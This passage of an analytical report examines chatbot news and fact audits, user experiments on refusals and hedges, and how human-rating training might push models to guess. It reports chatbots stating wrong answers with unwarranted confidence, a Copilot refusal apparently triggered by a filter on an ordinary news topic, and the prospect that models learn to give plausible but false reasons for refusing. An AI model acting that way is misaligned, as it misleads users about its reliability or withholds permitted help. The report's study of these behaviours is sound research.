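The Tow Center and *BMJ Open* studies audited chatbots as the public uses them, with whatever search tools, filters and instructions the companies had added. In the Tow Center's test, researchers took passages from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the article in its first three results, so the task was a simple lookup with answers anyone could verify.

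NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading online. Each audit uses ten claims and, according to Euronews (2025), three prompts for each claim. One prompt is neutral, another assumes that the claim is true, and the third tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard then counts how often the chatbots repeat the claim, refute it or give no response.

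*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in May and June 2025. Some added their own questions. Journalists graded the responses for accuracy, sourcing and other qualities.

The table gives the main figures from these four audits. Their error rates are not comparable because each audit used different questions and defined errors differently.

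| Audit | Size | Refusals | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tow Center, February 2025** | 1,600 queries | None by ChatGPT, more than half by Copilot | Over 60% of queries |
| **EBU and BBC, May and June 2025** | 3,113 questions | 0.5% | Serious inaccuracy in 20% of graded responses |
| **NewsGuard, August 2025** | 300 prompts | 0% | False claim repeated in 35% of responses |
| ***BMJ Open*** | 250 prompts | "Rare" | About half of responses "problematic" |

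The "problematic" category covers incomplete and misleading answers as well as false ones. Some of the *BMJ Open* questions, such as one about which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy, also encouraged bad answers.

Two British organisations have since tested newer models. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit research body, tested models including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o on more than 22,000 prompts about public services such as tax and benefits, and compared the answers with official information. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* covers the results, published in early 2026. Many answers were correct, but quality varied widely, especially on less common questions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, produced the false claim that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court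 order.

The fact-checking charity Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Its October report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found reliable answers to many of the questions, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. Recurring faults included giving outdated figures and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

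### How many errors refusals could have prevented

A refusal rate limits how many errors refusals can have prevented, though it doesn't show whether the assistants refused the right questions. In the EBU study, the assistants refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions. Journalists graded 2,709 responses to the shared questions and found a serious inaccuracy in 20% of them, or about 540. Even if each of the 17 refusals had prevented a serious inaccuracy, refusals would have prevented only about 3% of such errors.

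None of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit refused to answer, and neither did the models in the Open Data Institute's study, which attempted every query even when their answers were incomplete or wrong. The models may have had internal signals of uncertainty, but users got no refusals from which to infer it.

The risk of error varied widely across questions. In the EBU study, 47% of responses about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of responses about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The study suggests that fast-changing stories are hard for the assistants. A chatbot could have declined or hedged more often on such stories, even without an estimate of its own chance of being wrong.

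ChatGPT's hedges gave users little warning of errors in the Tow Center's test. It misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses. Even if all 15 hedges fell on wrong answers, the other 119 wrong answers were firm. In that best case, a user who trusted only the firm answers would have been wrong 64% of the time, compared with 67% for a user who trusted every answer.

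Full Fact's daily questions are a rough test of faithfulness because they show whether a chatbot's answers stay consistent. One question asked when England last won a major football trophy. Several models gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, complained that chatbots use the same confident tone whether their answers are correct or out of date.

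If the chatbot's answers changed between days because the model was uncertain, firm wording on all of them would misrepresent that uncertainty. The changes could also have come from different search results or a product update, and a test spread over weeks can't separate these causes from uncertainty. Asking the question many times within a few minutes would avoid most of this problem.

Faithful hedges would not have caught every error that Full Fact found. Several chatbots gave £8.86 as the weekly support payment for asylum seekers, although £9.95 had replaced it in June 2025. A model that learned the old figure might repeat it every time, so its confidence would be high and a firm answer would be faithful. On 4 August, Gemini reported 12,210 small-boat arrivals for the first half of the year. It had subtracted July's arrivals from a running total that also included 1 August. The subtraction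 was correct, and the model could easily repeat the error whenever it followed the same steps.

### Which questions the products refused

The Tow Center's test comes close to changing the risk of error while keeping the form of the question fixed. Some publishers block the software that AI companies use to collect web pages, which should make their articles harder for a chatbot to find. The passages and the request look much the same whether or not the publisher blocks this software. If a chatbot's refusals track risk, it should decline more often when the passage comes from a publisher that does.

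The Tow Center expected chatbots to decline questions about publishers that blocked them and answer questions about those that didn't, but it did not find this pattern. Copilot refused the most, although none of the 20 publishers blocked it. Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025) reports that when Gemini was tested on 100 passages from publishers that did block it, it declined 25, gave partly or completely wrong answers to 73, and was partly right on the other two.

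Blocking is an imperfect measure of the risk of error. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 passages that it should not have been able to reach, perhaps because other sites had copied or quoted the articles. A chatbot may also decline because its search found nothing, even when the publisher allows access. The risk of error is real in that case, but the audit's records of blocking don't show it.

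Copilot's many refusals may therefore have been well placed, or they may have withheld many correct answers. We could tell only by making Copilot answer the questions it refused. The same uncertainty affects the comparison between free and paid tools. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, identified more articles correctly than the free ones, Perplexity and Grok 2, but also made more errors, partly because they declined less often. We would expect this pattern from a lower threshold for answering, whether or not the tools' ability to rank questions by risk also changed.

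Some individual refusals seem to depend on the topic. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot about the Frosta case, Copilot replied that the topic was off-limits. The case, in which patients accused a doctor of abuse, was one of Norway's biggest news stories of the previous year. The EBU's report suggests that the subject of abuse triggered a safety filter. This is only one refusal, and Copilot might have got the facts wrong had it answered, but nothing in its reply indicated that it refused because it lacked knowledge.

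Search engines can also decline to answer by showing their usual links without an AI summary. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR used 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Google showed a summary for all but three, and most of its summaries refuted the false claim. Microsoft's Bing showed a summary for fewer than half, and most of those did not refute the claim.

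Bing was more selective than Google, but its summaries were no better. It might still have skipped the questions it would have summarized worst, since nobody knows what it would have written for them. The two companies also use different models and search results, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selectivity.

### Fewer refusals and more web search

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots failed to respond to 31% of its prompts in August 2024 and to none in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard links both changes to web search, which made chatbots more likely to discuss recent events but also exposed them to unreliable sites.

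That account is plausible, but the comparison depends heavily on the months chosen. The table adds the first audit, from July 2024, as reported in MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, and the audits from June and July 2025. The June figures come from Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025), and the July 2025 figures from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). Subtraction gives the share refuted in the two Augusts.

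| | Repeated the false claim | No response | Refuted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **July 2024** | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| **August 2024** | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| **June 2025** | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| **July 2025** | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| **August 2025** | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The rate of false claims almost doubled between the two Augusts, but between the two Julys it fell by a third while refusals dropped by 24 points. It also rose by 15 points from July to August 2025, when there were already few refusals. Each audit uses only ten claims, which change from month to month, so a few unusually persuasive falsehoods can change the average a lot. In June 2025, for example, six of 11 chatbots repeated a claim, also published by several established newspapers, that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran.

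We could try to estimate what the earlier refusals prevented by comparing the two Augusts. Refusals fell by 31 percentage points, while repeated falsehoods rose by 17 and refutations by 14. If nothing else had changed, the chatbots would have repeated a falsehood in 55% of the prompts they used to refuse, compared with 26% of those they already answered in 2024. That would mean they had mainly been refusing riskier prompts.

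Perplexity refuted every false claim in August 2024 but repeated 46.67% of false claims a year later, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. Since it hadn't refused to answer any of the claims in 2024, its errors must have increased for a reason other than fewer refusals, such as harder claims or worse search results. The same reason could account for much of the increase in the other chatbots.

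NewsGuard also publishes a "fail rate", which adds the prompts that got no response to those that produced a false claim. In a press release, NewsGuard (2025) reports that this rate fell from 49% to 35% in the same year that the rate of false claims almost doubled. A company that wanted a low fail rate would have no reason to let its chatbot decline to answer, because a refusal raises the rate as much as a false claim does. Kalai and colleagues describe this incentive to guess.

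In the BBC's tests, refusals and errors fell together. Gemini made 12 of the 13 refusals in the first round, in December 2024. The second round, about six months later, had only one refusal. Over the same period, the share of responses with serious inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%. Gemini had the largest drop in both refusals and serious inaccuracies, with the latter falling from 46% to 25%. These results are weak evidence about the effect of refusing less, because the questions and product versions differed between rounds and the second included only 237 responses, but they do show that refusals can fall without errors rising.

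Web search makes such trends hard to interpret because it changes the risk of error as well as the number of refusals. A chatbot without search has good reason to decline a question about yesterday's news, since its training data cannot contain the answer. With search, the risk falls if reliable reports are easy to find, but it can stay high if false reports dominate the results. A fall in refusals may therefore be a sensible response to lower risk, or it may come from a decision to answer more questions regardless of risk. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that over that year developers both added search and chose to have their chatbots answer more questions.

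Testing whether refusals track risk when a chatbot can search would require running the same prompts with search on and off, and forcing an answer to every refused question in both conditions. If search lowered the refusal rate mainly on questions it helped the chatbot answer correctly, the refusals would be tracking risk. If the rate fell equally on questions where search made no difference to accuracy, that would suggest a lower threshold for answering.

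A chatbot that can search the web must also decide when to search. In January 2026, *Wired* asked several AI products about the United States' capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Some gave wildly inaccurate answers, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Yona and colleagues argue that a model needs a sense of its own uncertainty to make this decision too. Without one, it may rely on memory when it should search, or trust a poor source over a correct answer it already had.

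More recent audits still find many errors. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. In May, the company Forum AI published an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

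Chatbots did better in the 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, refuting about three-quarters of the false narratives and leaving false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. When the researchers asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all of them rejected the premise. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the responses counted as failures offered useful context and links.

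## How people read refusals and firm answers

Refusals and hedges protect users only if users draw the right conclusions from them. Someone who has seen a chatbot decline several questions may trust its next answer more, reasoning that it would have declined again if it had been unsure. That reasoning is sound only if the chatbot tends to refuse questions it would have got wrong.

### When an answer deserves extra trust

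By Bayes' rule, the extra trust depends on how selectively the model answers:

odds that an answer is right = odds if the model had to answer everything × *k*/*m*

Here *k* is the share of questions the model answers among those it would get right, and *m* is the share it answers among those it would get wrong. If refusals are unrelated to the risk of error, *k* equals *m* and the odds stay the same. *k*/*m* is about 1.6 for the invented model whose answers were right 60% of the time, and exactly 1 for the one whose answers were right 48% of the time.

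The boost can also apply to some questions and not others. The invented model that refuses history questions at random gives better answers on average because it answers fewer history questions, but the history answers it does give are as unreliable as before. Safety-based refusals justify even less extra trust, since a chatbot that declines to explain how to pick a lock may still guess at a date.

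Users can't calculate *k* and *m*, because they never see the answers the model withheld. They can check the answers it gave, but telling a 60% success rate from a 48% one takes about 130 checked answers (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level), so most people will have to go by their impression of the system.

### A wrong answer or none

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied people's impressions of correct answers, fabrications and refusals in an online experiment with 599 US adults. Each participant saw 18 general-knowledge questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum, and clicked a button to reveal one of these three types of response. The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write all the responses in advance and told them to create the fabrications by changing important details in correct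 answers.

The participants were split into five groups. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals each, and two groups saw four each. Within each pair, one group saw only a statement that the AI was unable to answer. The other also saw a reason, either that the AI had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

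| | Satisfaction with correct answers | Satisfaction with fabrications | Satisfaction with refusals | Perceived accuracy of correct answers | Perceived accuracy of fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No refusals** | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| **Two, unexplained** | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| **Two, explained** | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| **Four, unexplained** | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
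| **Four, explained** | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

Participants rated the fabrications as less accurate than the correct answers, but found them much more satisfying than refusals. When there were two refusals, explaining them raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Across all 18 responses, the group with two explained refusals was slightly less satisfied on average than the group with none (3.21 against 3.38).

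This dislike of individual refusals did not extend to the system as a whole. At the end, the five groups gave the AI similar ratings for competence, trustworthiness, usefulness and other qualities.

Refusals also did not raise trust in the answers. Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers 0.06 to 0.12 points lower for the refusing systems than for the system that never refused, a difference within the margin of error. They did not think the refusing systems were more confident in their answers either. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users do not automatically recognise caution as good judgment.

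The systems that refused some questions were no more accurate on the ones they answered. The researchers rotated the refusals so that each question was refused equally often, and half of the answers were false in all five conditions. Participants were therefore right not to give the refusing systems' answers extra trust. The result suggests that a few refusals do not mislead people into trusting a system more, but it can't show whether people would notice if refusals did make the answers more reliable.

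The choice of questions may also have made the refusals look worse. Many were about everyday matters, such as whether tap water is safe to drink, and an AI that can't answer those may seem incompetent rather than careful. People might react better to an AI refusing to name an obscure stationmaster, but Nahar and colleagues left out obscure topics.

The researchers also measured each participant's need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty, using six statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." Participants with a high need for closure rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the refusing systems, while those with an average or low need showed no significant difference. Participants with a high need were also worse at telling correct answers from fabrications. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72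 points, compared with 0.93 for participants with a low need.

People with a high need for closure, who dislike uncertainty, may benefit most from well-placed refusals, even though they prefer a system that never refuses. However, when participants rated individual responses, they were about 1.9 points less satisfied with refusals than with answers, regardless of their need for closure.

### Selective financial advice

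*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on personal finance that measured whether people would act on an answer, which a satisfaction rating doesn't show. The researchers recruited 600 people and analysed data from 455 after excluding those who failed checks on attention, understanding or automated responses.

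Each participant made eight decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. They chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. For 213 participants, the AI gave advice every time. For the other 242, it displayed "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random from the third through the sixth. Every decision had two good options, and the AI's advice was always one of them. Participants never learned whether their choices were right.

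Wolczynski and colleagues then compared how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when everyone received advice. They classed as experts the 115 participants who had rated their own financial skills in roughly the top 30%.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-rated experts who took the advice** | 38.2% | 53.3% |
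| **Others who took the advice** | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| **Self-rated experts' final choices that were good** | 78% | 87% |
| **Others' final choices that were good** | 90% | 85% |

With selective advice, acceptance rose 15.1 points among self-rated experts and fell 5.3 points among the others. The drop alone was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups, about 19 points after adjustment for other factors, was (p = 0.016). When lower cut-offs classed more people as experts, the difference was smaller and no longer significant.

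The experts' better final choices are weaker evidence of a benefit, because the experts who received selective advice had also made slightly better first choices. Before seeing any advice, 71% of them chose a good option, compared with 65% of the experts who always received advice.

Selective advice seems to have prevented a decline in trust rather than created new trust. Among experts whose first choice was poor, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, but rose from 61% to 67% when it sometimes withheld advice. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this difference to the effort of weighing each recommendation against one's own judgment. Experts who received selective advice reported less of this effort (2.14 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). But in the main analysis, the reduced effort explained only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point rise in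 acceptance, so most of the rise needs another explanation.

One possibility is that the two groups also received different advice. When the selective AI gave no advice, the other AI recommended the alternative good option, even to people who had already chosen well. Participants who always received advice therefore saw the AI disagree with them about three times in the first six decisions, compared with once for the others. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that disagreements put experts off, but the group that always received advice included only 55 experts, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

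The instructions for the selective group also stated that the AI advised only when its input would be highly valuable, and that its recommendations were "high-confidence". In effect, participants were told to infer that the advice they received was more likely to be right, although the AI actually withheld advice at random. Experts accepted more advice when it was selective, but they were not significantly more confident in the AI's recommendations, so they apparently did not make that inference.

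### Whether people could learn from refusals

In both experiments, the researchers assigned refusals without regard to the system's risk of error. This let them isolate reactions to refusal itself, but it means neither study shows whether people would learn to use refusals that do track risk. Participants also received no feedback, so they could have noticed a pattern only by judging the answers themselves.

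A direct test would use two systems with the same knowledge and the same refusal rate. One would refuse the questions it was most likely to get wrong, and the other would refuse at random. Each participant would use one system long enough to check many of its answers. If participants using the first system came to rely on its answers more than those using the second, they would have learned something from its refusals.

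A related experiment suggests that people can learn this kind of lesson when conditions are favourable. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's judgment of which colour of dot was most common in a short animation, along with its stated confidence. The colours were equally common, so the confidence score was the only clue to whether the AI would count as correct. In each of 50 consecutive rounds, participants guessed whether the AI was right and immediately found out.

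When the AI's confidence scores were sensible, participants' guesses improved from 62% correct in the first ten rounds to 86% in the last ten. They did equally well by the end when the AI was consistently overconfident or underconfident. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never learned this pattern.

Learning from a chatbot's refusals would be much harder than learning from the confidence scores in this experiment. Those scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.99 by the bell-curve formula), far above the usual range for factual questions. Chatbot users also rarely find out at once whether an answer was right, and looking up the fact after a refusal doesn't show whether the chatbot would have got it wrong.

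Explicit guidance might help people interpret refusals. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that 76% of participants recognised an AI's underconfidence when they had help judging its confidence scores, significantly more than without help. To offer similar guidance for refusals, a developer would need to measure how often refusals prevent errors by making the model answer the questions it had refused.

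### Users of a research assistant that says "I don't know"

AVA, a research assistant built on a library of World Bank reports, links its refusals more closely to the risk of error. One component checks whether the reports support each draft answer and whether the sources agree. If the evidence is too thin or contradictory, AVA replies that it doesn't know, gives a short reason and suggests other ways to ask.

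*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) examines how more than 2,200 people in 116 countries used AVA. AVA refused between 40% and 70% of questions when its library held about 50 reports, but under 10% after the library grew to more than 4,000. We would expect this drop if refusals depend on the available evidence, although the users and their questions may also have changed over the same period.

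Most of the 20 AVA users interviewed welcomed its refusals. One said that AVA "does not fabricate" and that it provides no data when it doesn't know. This user treated the refusals as a reason to trust the answers, which participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues did not seem to do. AVA's users had more reason to do so, since they knew what the system covered and could click through to the page behind each claim. They also trusted the World Bank as a source, so their confidence in the answers did not come from the refusals alone.

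Others saw refusals as an obstacle. One user said that if AVA kept refusing, "I'm just going to go and use Google". Another found "I don't know" rude and wanted AVA to suggest what he might have meant. Several wanted it to help narrow down the question or point them to another source.

Some users treated a refusal as a reason to try again, and one described rewording a question until AVA answered. Rewording makes sense if the first wording missed a relevant report, but it can also defeat a well-placed refusal, because the user stops at the first answer. If a model refuses a risky question 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, four attempts will produce at least one answer 59% of the time.

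The interviews show how people interpreted refusals, but not how common each view is or whether it was justified. Karnatak and colleagues include AVA's developers, and the interviewees were survey respondents who volunteered. Nearly three-quarters of AVA's users never returned for a second session, and the sample may be missing people who left because of refusals.

### Firm wording and marked doubt

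The wording of a chatbot's answer also affects how much people rely on it. In a 2024 experiment described by Nahar and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", reduced people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. Karnatak and colleagues add that such hedges can reduce over-reliance and improve users' accuracy.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) report in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that people rely on plain statements even more than on ones with phrases such as "It's definitely". People therefore treat a chatbot's plain answer as a firm one, whether or not the chatbot has grounds for confidence.

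To isolate the effect of wording, Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual participants a hard geography question and only the opening of an AI's response, such as "I think it's...". Participants then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. They relied heavily on strongly worded openings in all five languages tested. They were also more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers hedge more often, so readers may take a hedge as politeness rather than a warning.

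Strong wording was a poor guide to accuracy. When the researchers prompted older models to state their certainty, 15% of GPT-4o's most certain answers were wrong, compared with 39% for Llama-3.1-70B and 49% for Llama-3.1-8B. The two Llama models were about equally accurate whether they sounded certain or doubtful, so a user would have gained little by trusting their firm answers and checking their hedged ones.

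More detailed signals of doubt can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment comparing ways to display a model's uncertainty. Marking it on individual tokens, the words and word fragments that make up an answer, made people agree with the AI more often. Marking it on the relations stated in the answer made them click fewer links and run fewer web searches, without making them agree more. They may have treated the markings as a substitute for checking. If a chatbot hedges often, an answer without a hedge could have the same effect, because users may assume the answer has already been checked.

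### How ratings could discourage refusals

People's reactions to refusals can affect how chatbots behave because developers use human ratings in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. If people rate refusals poorly, training could teach a chatbot to guess instead of refusing. Nahar and colleagues raise this concern, but they did not train a model in their experiment.

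Evidence supports parts of the chain. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites findings that people often prefer confident-sounding responses whether or not they are correct, and that models trained to predict those preferences tend to favour certainty over accuracy. In Wei and colleagues' TruthRL experiment, a model almost stopped refusing when the reward treated a refusal as an error. It is still an inference that ordinary users' dislike of refusals has had this effect on commercial chatbots.

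Training a model on satisfaction ratings could strongly discourage refusals. If a developer used the averages from the group with two unexplained refusals directly as rewards, a correct answer would earn 3.75, a fabrication 2.98 and a refusal 1.23. The model would then do better to answer than to refuse, even if its answer were certain to be wrong. Benchmarks that count only correct answers penalize refusals less, since they give a wrong answer and a refusal the same score.

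Careful fact-checking would reduce the problem but not remove it. If raters caught every false answer and gave it the lowest score of 1, refusing would pay only when the model was less than 8% confident:

(1.23 − 1) / (3.75 − 1) ≈ 0.08

This threshold rises to about 33% with the ratings for two explained refusals. Explaining refusals could therefore do a lot to protect them in training, as long as they remain rare.

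The ratings also contain some information about which questions to refuse. In the group with two unexplained refusals, replacing a correct answer with a refusal would lower satisfaction by 2.5 points, while replacing a fabricated answer would lower it by 1.8. A model that had to refuse a fixed number of questions would therefore keep satisfaction highest by refusing the ones it was likely to get wrong. But these ratings would not lead a model to refuse any questions unless it had to, because both kinds of replacement lower satisfaction.

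Real training differs from this calculation in ways that could reduce the penalty for refusing. Raters often compare two responses to the same question, while these participants saw one at a time. A developer can also tell raters to reward honesty or add a separate reward for accuracy. The participants mostly agreed that refusing is more ethical than risking false information (average 4.12 out of 5). They also judged the refusing systems no more harshly overall, so refusals might lower ratings of whole conversations less than ratings of single responses.

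The form of a refusal also affects how people rate it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), which studied safety-based refusals, found that people reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, explanations raised satisfaction even though the researchers had assigned them without regard to whether the evidence contained a gap or conflict. A model trained on such ratings could learn to give plausible reasons for its refusals, whether or not they are the real ones.
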